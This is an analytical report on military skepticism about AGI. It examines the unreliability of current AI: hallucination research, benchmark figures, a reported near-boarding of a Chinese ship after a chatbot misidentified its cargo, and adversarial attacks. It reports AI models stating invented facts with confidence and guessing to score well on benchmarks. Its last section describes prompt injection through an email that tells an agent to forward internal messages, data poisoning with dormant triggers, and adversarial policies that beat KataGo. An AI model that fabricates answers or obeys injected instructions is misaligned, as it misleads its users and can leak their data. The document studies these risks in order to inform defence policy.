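# Brittleness and Unreliability of Current AI as an Argument in Military Skepticism about AGI

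## Who the military skeptics are and what they argue

Military skeptics of artificial general intelligence (AGI) take part in defense debates, chiefly American ones, about how soon machines will match people at thinking and what armed forces should do in the meantime. Today's AI systems make up facts, perform poorly in unfamiliar conditions and can be deceived, and the skeptics argue that nobody should expect a trustworthy machine strategist to develop from them soon. They are responding to officials, legislators and technology executives who expect AGI within a few years and want Washington to prepare for it.

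That expectation has influenced American law. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill in the U.S. Congress to create a Pentagon steering committee on AGI, which would analyze the models and technologies that might lead to it. In December Congress enacted a version of the committee under a vaguer name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Pentagon's deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would lead it together. The committee must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A draft amendment that reached the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would go further and have the Pentagon work out how to limit the spread of AGI.

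Some people on this side predict when AGI will arrive. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University Press, puts it a decade away or less. Others only ask what would happen if it came. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre (2025), a vice president at the research organization RAND, asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if, in the next few years, a company announced a model equal to a million top-ranked programmers. That question matters even if AGI is unlikely, so doubts about the date only partly answer it.

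### The terms of the dispute

Most of the debate is about large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network trained to predict text. Once trained, it can answer questions, write, reason in steps and use software tools. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages.

AGI means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most cognitive work, though people in this debate define it quite differently. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. The Marine Corps article defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds people in every useful domain. Someone can therefore give the second almost no chance before 2040 without contradicting someone who expects the first by 2030.

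A strategic agent is a system that could reliably form and pursue plans in a conflict against thinking opponents, when information is incomplete and the stakes are high. This is a narrower concept than AGI, and closer to what soldiers worry about.

Capability is what a system can do at its best or on a typical attempt. Reliability is how consistently it does what it is capable of, across repeated attempts and changing conditions. A model that drafts a sound supply plan nine times in ten, but on the tenth includes a port that doesn't exist, has the capability, yet a staff officer might still refuse to use it. Two kinds of unreliability come up constantly: hallucination, in which a model presents a false or invented statement as fact, and brittleness, a sharp loss of performance when conditions differ from those a system was trained or tested on. Deployment readiness is whether a system is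 dependable enough for a particular use now, while timelines concern when AI will reach a given level of capability.

### Horowitz and Kahn's case against the dash

In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a September 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn told Washington to stop organizing its policy around AGI. Horowitz directs Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, and Kahn is an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They were responding to people such as Senator Richard Blumenthal, who told a 2024 hearing that the latest prediction put AGI one to three years away, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who told Donald Trump just before his second inauguration that AGI would arrive within Trump's term. They were also responding to a congressional commission on China that had called for an AGI effort on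 the scale of the Manhattan Project.

The article contains only about a sentence of technical evidence, though people read it as a verdict on the technology. According to the article, the most advanced LLMs "still face many of the same challenges they faced in 2022". It lists shallow reasoning, brittle generalization, hallucinations, and a lack of long-term memory, continual learning, and genuine metacognition (roughly, a grasp of one's own thinking and its limits). It treats GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, as a normal advance.

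The list mixes failures of reliability with gaps in capability. Hallucination is a failure of reliability, since a model that hallucinates can often give the right answer but sometimes doesn't, while a model that can't keep learning after training lacks a capability. Horowitz and Kahn count the ability to learn new things as part of AGI, so a model without it falls short of their definition however dependable it is. That gap may not matter at all to a quartermaster looking up a spare part, but an occasional invented part number matters a great deal.

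Horowitz and Kahn's argument rests mostly on their reference to 2022. Models still fail in the same ways after three years of heavy investment, which suggests that the failings are hard to fix and is at least an argument about pace. Present failures alone would be weak evidence about 2030. But Horowitz and Kahn attach no measurements to any item, so a reader can't tell whether hallucination had fallen by a tenth since 2022 or by nine tenths. This is also the part of the article that goes out of date fastest, since it describes the models of September 2025. More than a year of new models has followed, and anyone who repeats the list now has to check each item again.

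Their other arguments don't depend on model errors. They argue that researchers can't agree on what AGI is, so nobody knows what would count as winning the race to build it. They also argue that general-purpose technologies spread slowly. Volta built a battery in 1799, but most homes didn't have power outlets until well over a century later. Horowitz had made a related objection that June in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), arguing that nuclear comparisons inflate expectations of AI. The electricity example seems right about how long a technology takes to change a country, but it has no bearing on when a laboratory might build AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of forecasting methods, distinguishes between demonstrating a capability, deploying it, and transforming society, because the three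 may happen at very different times.

Horowitz and Kahn instead want government to adopt more AI, and faster. They would start with dull work such as logistics, predictive maintenance, cybersecurity and acquisition paperwork, and they would train public employees to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. They report that by some estimates more than 80 percent of AI projects fail to deliver. But they trace many failed pilots to integration problems or tools that didn't fit the problem, so the figure is poor evidence about the models themselves.

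### Martell's warnings

The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Craig Martell, had raised the worry about reliability two years earlier. He had run machine learning at Lyft and Dropbox before taking the job in 2022. At a conference in Baltimore in May 2023, he said that generative AI had him "scared to death" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon chief AI officer 'scared to death' of potential for AI*, 2023). He mostly meant disinformation, because ChatGPT speaks fluently and with authority, people believe it even when it is wrong, and an adversary could exploit that. He also feared that the department would trust such tools before it had any means of validating them. Lt. Gen. Robert Skinner, who ran the Defense Information Systems Agency and had opened his own keynote with an AI clone of his voice, told reporters that he wasn't scared.

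That August, at the DEF CON hacker convention, Martell gave his reasons for this fear, according to VentureBeat. An LLM predicts the next word from the words before it, but humans evolved to treat anything that speaks fluently as a reasoning being, so we are, he said, "duped by fluency". The model's mistakes sound as confident as the rest of its text, and someone has to find them, which takes real effort in thirty paragraphs. Worse, people most want to ask an LLM about subjects they don't know, where they are least able to spot an error.

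Martell wanted "five nines" of correctness, or 99.999 percent, when a soldier asks a model how to set up new equipment, because an invented instruction could make the equipment blow up. That standard allows one wrong answer in 100,000, compared with 1,000 from a model that is right 99 percent of the time. Martell didn't explain how he arrived at the figure, which is best read as an illustration of the gap in reliability between a good chatbot and a field manual. He proposed that the AI community write acceptability conditions, which are measurable standards for each kind of use. The Decoder's *Top Pentagon official warns against use of generative AI in military* adds that he wanted a model's output to be validated automatically before anyone acted on it.

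Martell also told that audience that LLMs don't reason. That claim was about the models of mid-2023, and it has held up much less well than the rest of the talk. His argument about checking doesn't depend on it. A model could reason very well, err once in a thousand answers, and still leave the soldier to work out which answer was wrong.

In an interview later that year, he said he wanted "justified confidence" in a system, based on experience with it. He had that confidence in his car's adaptive cruise control but not in its lane-keeping, which he thought terrible and never used. According to SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A*, his staff were then studying more than 160 possible uses of generative AI, and he thought first drafts of text or code might be low-risk, since a person edits the draft and a compiler tests the code. He sounded much the same at his last congressional hearing, in March 2024.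 He testified that hallucination "hasn't gone away yet" and that some research suggested it never would, but that he was very uncomfortable with output that is difficult to validate, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon's outgoing AI chief warns Congress on safety, accuracy risks* (2024).

The record weighs against counting Martell as an AGI skeptic. At the same hearing he said that AI is neither a panacea nor "a Pandora's box", and The Washington Times (2024) described him as still bullish on its ultimate potential. In January 2026, by then chief technology officer of Lockheed Martin, he complained that industry had "punted the evaluation" of its AI to the customer, as Marjorie Censer reported for *Aerospace America*. He calls AI "just a statistical technology", which hints that he sees limits to it, but he does not say in any of these statements when AGI will come or that it won't.

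### Three camps, and three uses of the same evidence

In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (2025), Joseph Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, sorts the national security debate by how fast people expect AI to progress. Sprinters think AGI is imminent. They include Altman and, within the national security community, the former White House adviser Ben Buchanan. Marathoners expect AI to change one sector after another, without AGI by 2030 and possibly without it ever. Skeptics think AGI is decades away if it comes at all, and Webster's examples are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Horowitz and Kahn, who tell Washington to run a marathon, would count as marathoners.

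The sorting matters because each camp would spend money differently. Sprinters would build huge data centers for training models, even if that meant scaling back a new fighter or attack submarine. Skeptics would buy ships and standoff weapons. Marathoners would spend on putting existing models to work. Webster sides with the marathoners for now, largely because a country that holds back and turns out to be wrong has few ways to catch up. That is a reason not to bet on the skeptics, but it doesn't settle whether they are right. He also points out that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold in two years, but making answers of the same quality cheaper doesn't make them more dependable.

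Webster groups people by when they think AGI will come, not by what they would let a machine do. In arguments about what machines should be allowed to do, people use the evidence of unreliability for at least three different purposes.

Some writers, including Horowitz and Kahn, cite the brittleness of current AI as a reason to doubt near-term AGI, as does Trent Kannegieter, who argued in Lawfare against "AGI by 2027". Jon Lindsay, a scholar of technology and war at Georgia Tech, is the bluntest skeptic. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero". He defines AGI as a single system that exceeds people in all cognitive areas, which is a very high bar, and his doubts don't rest mainly on error rates. He thinks machines can observe, predict and act, but the judgment that guides military decisions, including goals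 and values, remains human. He still sees an important role for AI in national security organizations.

Others oppose a particular use of AI, and their objections don't depend on predictions about future AI. According to the AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, objects to using LLMs in military decision-making because they are too inaccurate for safety-critical work, and she doubts that human reviewers would catch every mistake.

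Another group wants the military to adopt AI and test it properly. Martell places himself in this group. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) also belongs here, since it calls for the military to evaluate vendors' claims in-house and deploy AI in phases. It criticizes both salesmen who gloss over hallucination and alarmists who test off-the-shelf models without adjusting them.

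Retired Air Force Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan's views show that concern about AI's reliability need not imply doubt about AGI. He and Philip Reiner wrote the foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey of more than 100 national security practitioners by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026). They write that the Pentagon's hardest-won lesson is that algorithms fail "exactly where the data is dirtiest", where testing falls short and when the stakes are highest. AGI skeptics could agree with that, but Shanahan and Reiner also assume that AI may become extraordinarily powerful, and they worry about losing control of it. They want more testing capacity because they take such systems seriously.

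### The argument in premises

Written out, the skeptical argument has two premises and two possible conclusions:

1. A strategic agent must be dependable under deception, in novel situations and when the stakes are high.
2. Current AI systems are not dependable under those conditions.

3a. So nobody should give current systems such roles now.

3b. So systems that could fill such roles are far off.

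Premise 1 can't require perfect dependability, because opponents also deceive human commanders and defeat them by surprise. "Dependable" has to mean dependable enough, probably compared with the people who would otherwise do the job. Premise 2 is a matter of measurement, and it describes AI at a particular time.

Getting from there to 3a requires assuming that errors in this role would do serious harm, that human review or other software wouldn't catch enough of them, and that going ahead is riskier than waiting. Khlaaf partly supports the second assumption by doubting that human review is an effective check. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that waiting may give a decisive advantage to a rival that adopts AI sooner. None of these considerations involves a forecast of AI progress.

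Claim 3b needs a premise about the rate of change. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the failings have outlasted three years of effort, so they will probably last a good while longer. Lindsay argues on principle that judgment isn't the kind of thing a machine can take over. A run of measurements showing improvement would undermine the first argument but hardly affect the second.

3b alone also does not establish any claim about AGI, because the usual definitions of AGI do not require a system to hold up under enemy deception. A system might match people at most cognitive work, and a prudent general might still refuse to let it plan a campaign. To conclude that AGI is far off, a skeptic has to add that whatever makes today's systems unreliable also keeps them from general ability.

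Conclusion 3b could also turn out false well before 3a does. 3a holds for a given role until some system passes the tests for it, but 3b could already be false if error rates were falling fast enough that a system fit for the role was only a year or two away.

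## Hallucination: how models come to state falsehoods and what follows in intelligence work

Premise 2, that current systems are not dependable, covers several different failures. Martell complained of hallucination, as did Horowitz and Kahn, and researchers can now explain its causes fairly well. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the two stages of LLM training. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI and the fourth at Georgia Tech.

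"Why Language Models Hallucinate," a paper co-written by Adam Kalai, starts with a small experiment. Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for his birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. When they asked three popular models for the title of his dissertation, each gave a different plausible but incorrect title, and two also gave his university as Harvard or MIT instead of Carnegie Mellon.

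### Facts with no pattern behind them

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Much of what it learns follows patterns, so after enough English it can correctly spell words it has rarely seen. Birthdays follow no pattern, because the date can't be worked out from a person's name or career. The model learns a birthday that the text mentions hundreds of times, such as Einstein's, but probably not one that appears once, in an obituary. It has still learned what a sentence about a birthday looks like, so it produces one anyway and fills in a date.

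Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by way of an easier task. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random errors, and sort the true from the false. Any language model can do the sorting: count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that the model's own error rate when it writes must be at least

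error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible false ones. For birthdays the middle term is tiny, because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the gap between how much probability the model gives to the statements it rates as likely and how often those statements turn up in real text. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero, because if scaling those probabilities up or down would fit the text better, training would already have done it. So where nobody could sort true from false using the training text, the model has to make errors when it writes.

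The theory also roughly predicts how common these errors are. Alan Turing worked out that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how much the sample has missed. Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. That holds even if every sentence in the training data is true, and the many falsehoods in real training data add to the errors.

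Intelligence work is full of facts that appear in one document or none, such as what a particular ship is carrying on a particular voyage. These facts can't be worked out from general reading about shipping, so a model can answer questions about the history of naval blockades very well and still have no information about that ship's cargo.

Other hallucinations have a different cause, and better models do avoid them. When the researchers asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in steps, spells the word out letter by letter and correctly answers one. Skeptics who cite hallucination as a sign of shallow reasoning are thinking of errors like this one. The birthday error is not a failure of reasoning, since even a much more intelligent system would not know the date without access to records.

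### Why guessing survives further training

The second stage, post-training, turns the imitator into an assistant and is partly meant to reduce falsehoods. It removes many common misconceptions but has been less successful at stopping models from guessing, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to the way benchmarks are scored. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore rank above an otherwise identical model that never does, and developers who tune their models to climb these rankings are training them to guess.

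Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to state the price in the question. The exam sets a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose chance of being right is p can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80 percent sure would expect to lose a full point by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it should decline, while one that is 95 percent sure would expect to gain half a point. Martell's "five nines" would set the price of one wrong answer at 99,999 points.

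The algebra is sound, but the paper doesn't show how much of the hallucination in real products comes from flawed benchmarks. It offers proofs and a survey of benchmarks, but no experiment that retrains a model under the new scoring rules. The diagnosis is also convenient for a laboratory because it spreads the blame across the whole field. Still, the paper makes a prediction that matters to the skeptics' case. If the scoring incentive is a large part of the problem, hallucination should fall when developers start to care about a different score.

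### How often current models make things up

Public tests provide some evidence about military tools, because the military uses much the same models. A Pentagon official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release.

The most useful current test is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026. It measures what models can recall by asking factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Each wrong answer cancels a right one and declining carries no penalty, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with t set at 0.5. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, answered 79 percent of the questions correctly, for a net score of 67. These scores imply that it answered about 12 percent incorrectly and declined or only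 partly answered the remaining 9 percent.

The same subtraction works for earlier leaders. In an older edition of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the best recall, with 67 percent right and a net score of 43. In the spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the best recall, and Artificial Analysis scored it at 57 percent right and a net 20.

| Model with the best recall | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Wrong, as a share of all it failed to get right |
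|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | 57% | 37% | 6% | about 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (before the October revision) | 67% | 24% | 9% | about 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |

The share of wrong answers from the best-informed model fell by about two thirds within the year. The last step probably understates the improvement, because the October revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Horowitz and Kahn were right that models still hallucinate, as they did in 2022. But a fall of this size is hard to reconcile with the view that the problem isn't improving, and any forecast that hallucination will block AGI by 2027 has to account for it.

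The last column shows less progress. When Fable 5.2 doesn't have the right answer, it states a wrong one more than half the time. Artificial Analysis calls this figure the "hallucination rate", and people easily misread it as the share of all answers that are wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon do far better, at 4 percent, so at most 4 percent of all their answers can have been wrong. A low rate on its own proves little, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer nearly every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the older edition, at 1 percent.

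Which model is best therefore depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a wrong answer lost 9 points, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12, or −29, and an officer would do better with a model that never answered. Gemini 4 Argon would score above zero as long as it got a little over a quarter of the questions right. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Fable, since it wasn't told about such a penalty and might have declined to answer more often if it had been. But a military buyer who picks the top model on the leaderboard is accepting a standard under which 50% confidence is enough to answer.

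System cards, the technical documents that laboratories publish with new models, don't show hallucination declining steadily from version to version. Anthropic found hallucination "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. But it also found that Mythos 5.1 declines closed-book questions less often than Mythos 5 did, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score fell slightly. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first in recall on Artificial Analysis' test but 15th at avoiding invented answers. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes the later Claude Opus 5 as more prone to hallucination than Fable 5. How readily a model answers is partly a design choice, and developers have both increased and reduced it.

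OpenAI's numbers for its newest generation are harder to evaluate. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Fortune (2026) that the system card for GPT-6 Astra gave "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination test and omitted even the number of questions.

All of these tests measure memory, but an analyst would normally let the model search. OpenAI's figures for models with search date from 2025 and describe models several generations old. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5 percent of the factual claims from GPT-5's reasoning version were wrong, compared with 12.7 percent for its predecessor o3. Both models could browse, so search alone didn't account for the difference. A model that writes long answers can also have a low error rate per claim and still make errors in many responses. According to AIgazine's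 secondhand account of the GPT-5.2 system card, 0.8 percent of claims were wrong, but 5.8 percent of responses contained a major error.

Another kind of test, closer to an analyst's job, has the model summarize a document and checks whether the summary adds anything the document doesn't support. CodingFleet, a vendor's blog and so a weak source, reported error rates from the Vectara leaderboard in mid-2026 of 9.3 percent for GPT-5.5 and 12.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models have replaced both. Opus 4.7 did worse here although it had beaten GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis' net score that spring, so a good result on recall doesn't guarantee faithfulness to a source.

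### The Chinese ship

The best-known case of an AI error in intelligence work comes from a CNN story published on September 18, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which rests on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not reply to CNN, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026).

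Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) recounts CNN's report in full. In the spring, during the American war with Iran, an analyst at U.S. Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence from government databases and identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. CNN couldn't establish whether the chatbot was commercial or built for the government. A former senior official told the network that the two aren't necessarily very different.

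The military prepared to intercept the ship, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two of the sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and one of those two and a third person said planes were already in the air. Officials examined the report only shortly before the operation. They found that an analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the material on board, and the military called the operation off. One source described the report as "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

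That last gap limits what anyone can conclude about the model, because nobody outside knows how the chatbot got the cargo wrong. It may have invented a detail, misread an entry in the manifest, or drawn a bad inference from accurate reports. Inventing a detail would be a textbook hallucination, but human analysts also draw bad inferences from accurate reports.

An analyst circulated a claim about nuclear weapons parts that rested on a chatbot's identification, and forces began to move before anyone checked it. Automation bias may have played a part. When officials did check, they found the error in time, which suggests that they could have found it before any aircraft took off. Apparently no rule required anyone to check. CNN found no single standard across the military and intelligence agencies for verifying AI-generated information (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept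 of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). Officials told the network that different parts of government use different tools under different orders and safety standards (The Jerusalem Post, *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*).

The second use of AI probably did as much damage as the first. Language models are best at formatting and summarizing. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) tested Microsoft's Copilot, then running on GPT-4 Turbo, and found that it summarized a handbook and a mission report well, but gave different answers to the same questions on another day for no apparent reason. A report in the proper format used to be weak evidence that someone trained had worked through the material. It no longer is, because a chatbot can produce the format in seconds, but readers up the chain of command still treat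 it as evidence. Martell spoke at DEF CON about people "duped by fluency", and in this case a report's format misled an institution. A line at the top of the report could easily have disclosed the use of AI.

The incident supports the skeptics on conclusion 3a for one use: nobody should send a chatbot's identification of a ship's cargo to commanders unverified. It doesn't give an error rate, because nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports were right that spring. It also doesn't settle whether the tools are worth having. *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Defense One, 2026) reports that in August, between the incident and CNN's story, the head of Special Operations Command, Admiral Frank Bradley, said faster AI-enabled analysis was making possible missions that would have been impossible years ago. Fortune (2024) reported a benefit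 from before ChatGPT: in a 2019 operation called Sable Spear, a contractor's generative AI summarized evidence for potential criminal cases and saved American agencies countless hours of work. Warnings also predate the incident. *The Dangers of Overreliance* (Clark, 2025), a commentary by a former intelligence officer for special operations units, appeared in a West Point journal the summer before.

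### Is hallucination inherent?

Martell told Congress in 2024 that some research suggested hallucination would never go away. Such research exists, but it proves less than people think. One well-known result is Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). A later theoretical paper, *Innovation* (2026), spells out the definitions behind it. In this framework, a fact is any statement that belongs to the kind of documents the model learned from, whether or not it is true. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a correct one. Any probability above zero counts, so a model that does this once in a billion sentences still hallucinates by this definition.

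Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining alone. Their counterexample is a system that combines a calculator with a fixed list of questions and answers and responds "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. The δ term in the inequality allows a model to make fewer errors than the bound seems to require if it imitates the training text less faithfully, and post-training can have that effect. But avoiding errors limits a model's breadth. They cite proofs that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones.

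"Inherent" can therefore mean two things. One is that a model forced to answer every question can't avoid all errors. This is true: if a birthday appears nowhere in the model's data, a forced guess will be wrong 364 times in 365. The other is that nobody can make the errors rare or get the model to flag them. A skeptic needs this second meaning to argue from hallucination to 3b, but usually has evidence only for the first. No theorem here implies the second, and the measurements suggest otherwise. In April 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on a deliberately hard set of questions from Wikipedia articles that had existed in only one language. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the results, the model answered "Unsure" 55.2 percent of the time and was wrong 12.1 percent of the time.

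Abstention works only if a model detects its uncertainty and reports it. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. This looks easier to fix than ignorance, because the uncertainty was there to report, and Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that a model's internal activity carries usable signals about whether its answer is right. Frequent abstention would annoy a user who wants a quick answer, but in the case of the ship, "the manifest is not enough to identify this cargo" would have been good intelligence.

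Retrieval, in which the model looks things up before it answers, directly addresses the problem of rare facts, and several studies have found that it reduces hallucination. It doesn't help with miscalculation, and the incentive to guess remains when the search turns up nothing clear. The chatbot in the ship case was wrong even though it could draw on both open sources and classified databases.

Cross-checking works because invented answers tend to vary. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday, which would have given a user reason to trust none of them. Software can make the same comparison automatically. This won't catch an error that the model makes every time, such as a falsehood repeated in its training text. To catch those, someone has to compare the output with the source documents. A legal benchmark run by Artificial Analysis now includes this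 check and gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, however good the rest is. This is close to the grading change that Kalai and colleagues asked for.

The remaining reply, that human analysts make mistakes too, is hard to assess without comparable error rates. In late February, in the same war, an American missile strike on an Iranian school killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators traced it to unconnected databases and an intelligence analyst's note that others had missed, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarized reporting by the Los Angeles Times. The military was using AI to select targets at the time, so this isn't a clean case of human error, though the two failures that investigators named were not hallucinations. The strike does show that intelligence work without chatbots is also flawed. But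 one disaster and one misidentified ship aren't enough to estimate error rates for analysts and chatbots. To measure those rates, an agency could give the same manifests, with known cargoes, to analysts working alone and to analysts working with a model, and count the mistakes.

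## Adversarial vulnerability: systems that an opponent can deliberately mislead

Comparing analysts and chatbots on the same manifests would measure only ordinary mistakes, because nobody would have written those manifests to fool a machine, as someone might in a war. A smuggler who guessed that a chatbot would read the paperwork could try different wordings on a similar chatbot until it described the cargo as tractor parts. Most civilian software doesn't face this problem. Software that looks for tumors in hospital scans, for example, has no opponent trying to fool it. Banks and spam filters do have opponents, but few of them have an intelligence service.

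An adversarial attack is an input or piece of training data that an opponent designs to make an AI system fail. The skeptics' first premise is that a strategic agent must be dependable under deception, and ordinary accuracy figures provide very little evidence of such dependability.

### Average error and error under attack

Let f be the system, x an ordinary case such as a photograph of a tank, and y the right answer. Let A(x) be all the versions of that case that the opponent could produce without changing the right answer, such as the same tank in different paint or under netting. Then

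average error = E[ 1{f(x) ≠ y} ]

worst-case error = E[ max over x′ in A(x) of 1{f(x′) ≠ y} ]

where 1{…} is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and E averages over ordinary cases. The second line counts a case as a failure if even one version of it fools the system. Suppose a program misidentifies one tank in a thousand, but a certain paint pattern makes it misidentify any tank. Its average error is 0.1 percent and its worst-case error is 100 percent. A test on randomly chosen photographs would probably never include the pattern.

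Worst-case error assumes that the opponent finds the input that causes it. Real opponents get a limited number of tries, so researchers often report how many attacks succeed within k attempts. If each attempt worked independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. An attack that works 1 percent of the time would then have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

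### What the opponent must control

One way to mislead an AI system is to alter something physical in its sensor's view, such as a vehicle's paint or the surface of a road. The defender then sees a normal picture with a confident but wrong label. In one experiment, stickers on a test track made a Tesla swerve into the oncoming lane. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), by Browne of the U.S. Air Force and Bailey of the National Intelligence University, describes a target-recognition program that works in clear weather but fails against adversarial camouflage. They note that such a program could reach level 7 on the military's nine-level scale of technological readiness, which requires a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They want readiness tests to include inputs crafted to confuse the system.

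Another route, prompt injection, hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. An LLM receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, so it may obey a sentence in a document as if its user had written it. The opponent needs to control only some of the text that the agent will read, perhaps an email or a document left for the other side to capture. Anthropic gives the example of an email whose hidden text tells an agent to forward a month of internal messages. The user, who asked for a summary of the inbox, may see only a normal summary. There is usually a log of the agent's actions, but it is so long that few people would read it.

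In data poisoning, an opponent corrupts a model by getting material into its training data, possibly years before anyone uses it. The model can still pass its tests, because the bad behavior can stay dormant until a particular trigger appears. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to install such a trigger in models of quite different sizes, though it only made them write gibberish. A military that trains a model on its own classified imagery can guard that imagery, but if it buys a commercial LLM, it takes on the risk of any poisoned documents the developer collected from the web.

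### A superhuman Go program that amateurs' victims could beat

The best evidence that skill doesn't protect a system from deception comes from the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the experiments began, learned by playing against itself. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and the amount of search is measured in "visits". With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

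Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect its internal workings. The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. Training it took 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. Giving KataGo a simple rule about when to pass stopped this attack completely.

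The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched program. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. This attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search lowered the attacker's win rate, but it still won 72 percent of 50 games at 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

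The attacker is bad at Go and loses to amateurs. Training it took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo, but a person can use the exploit it found without computer assistance. One of the researchers, an expert player, did so after learning it from the game records, and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 percent of games. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

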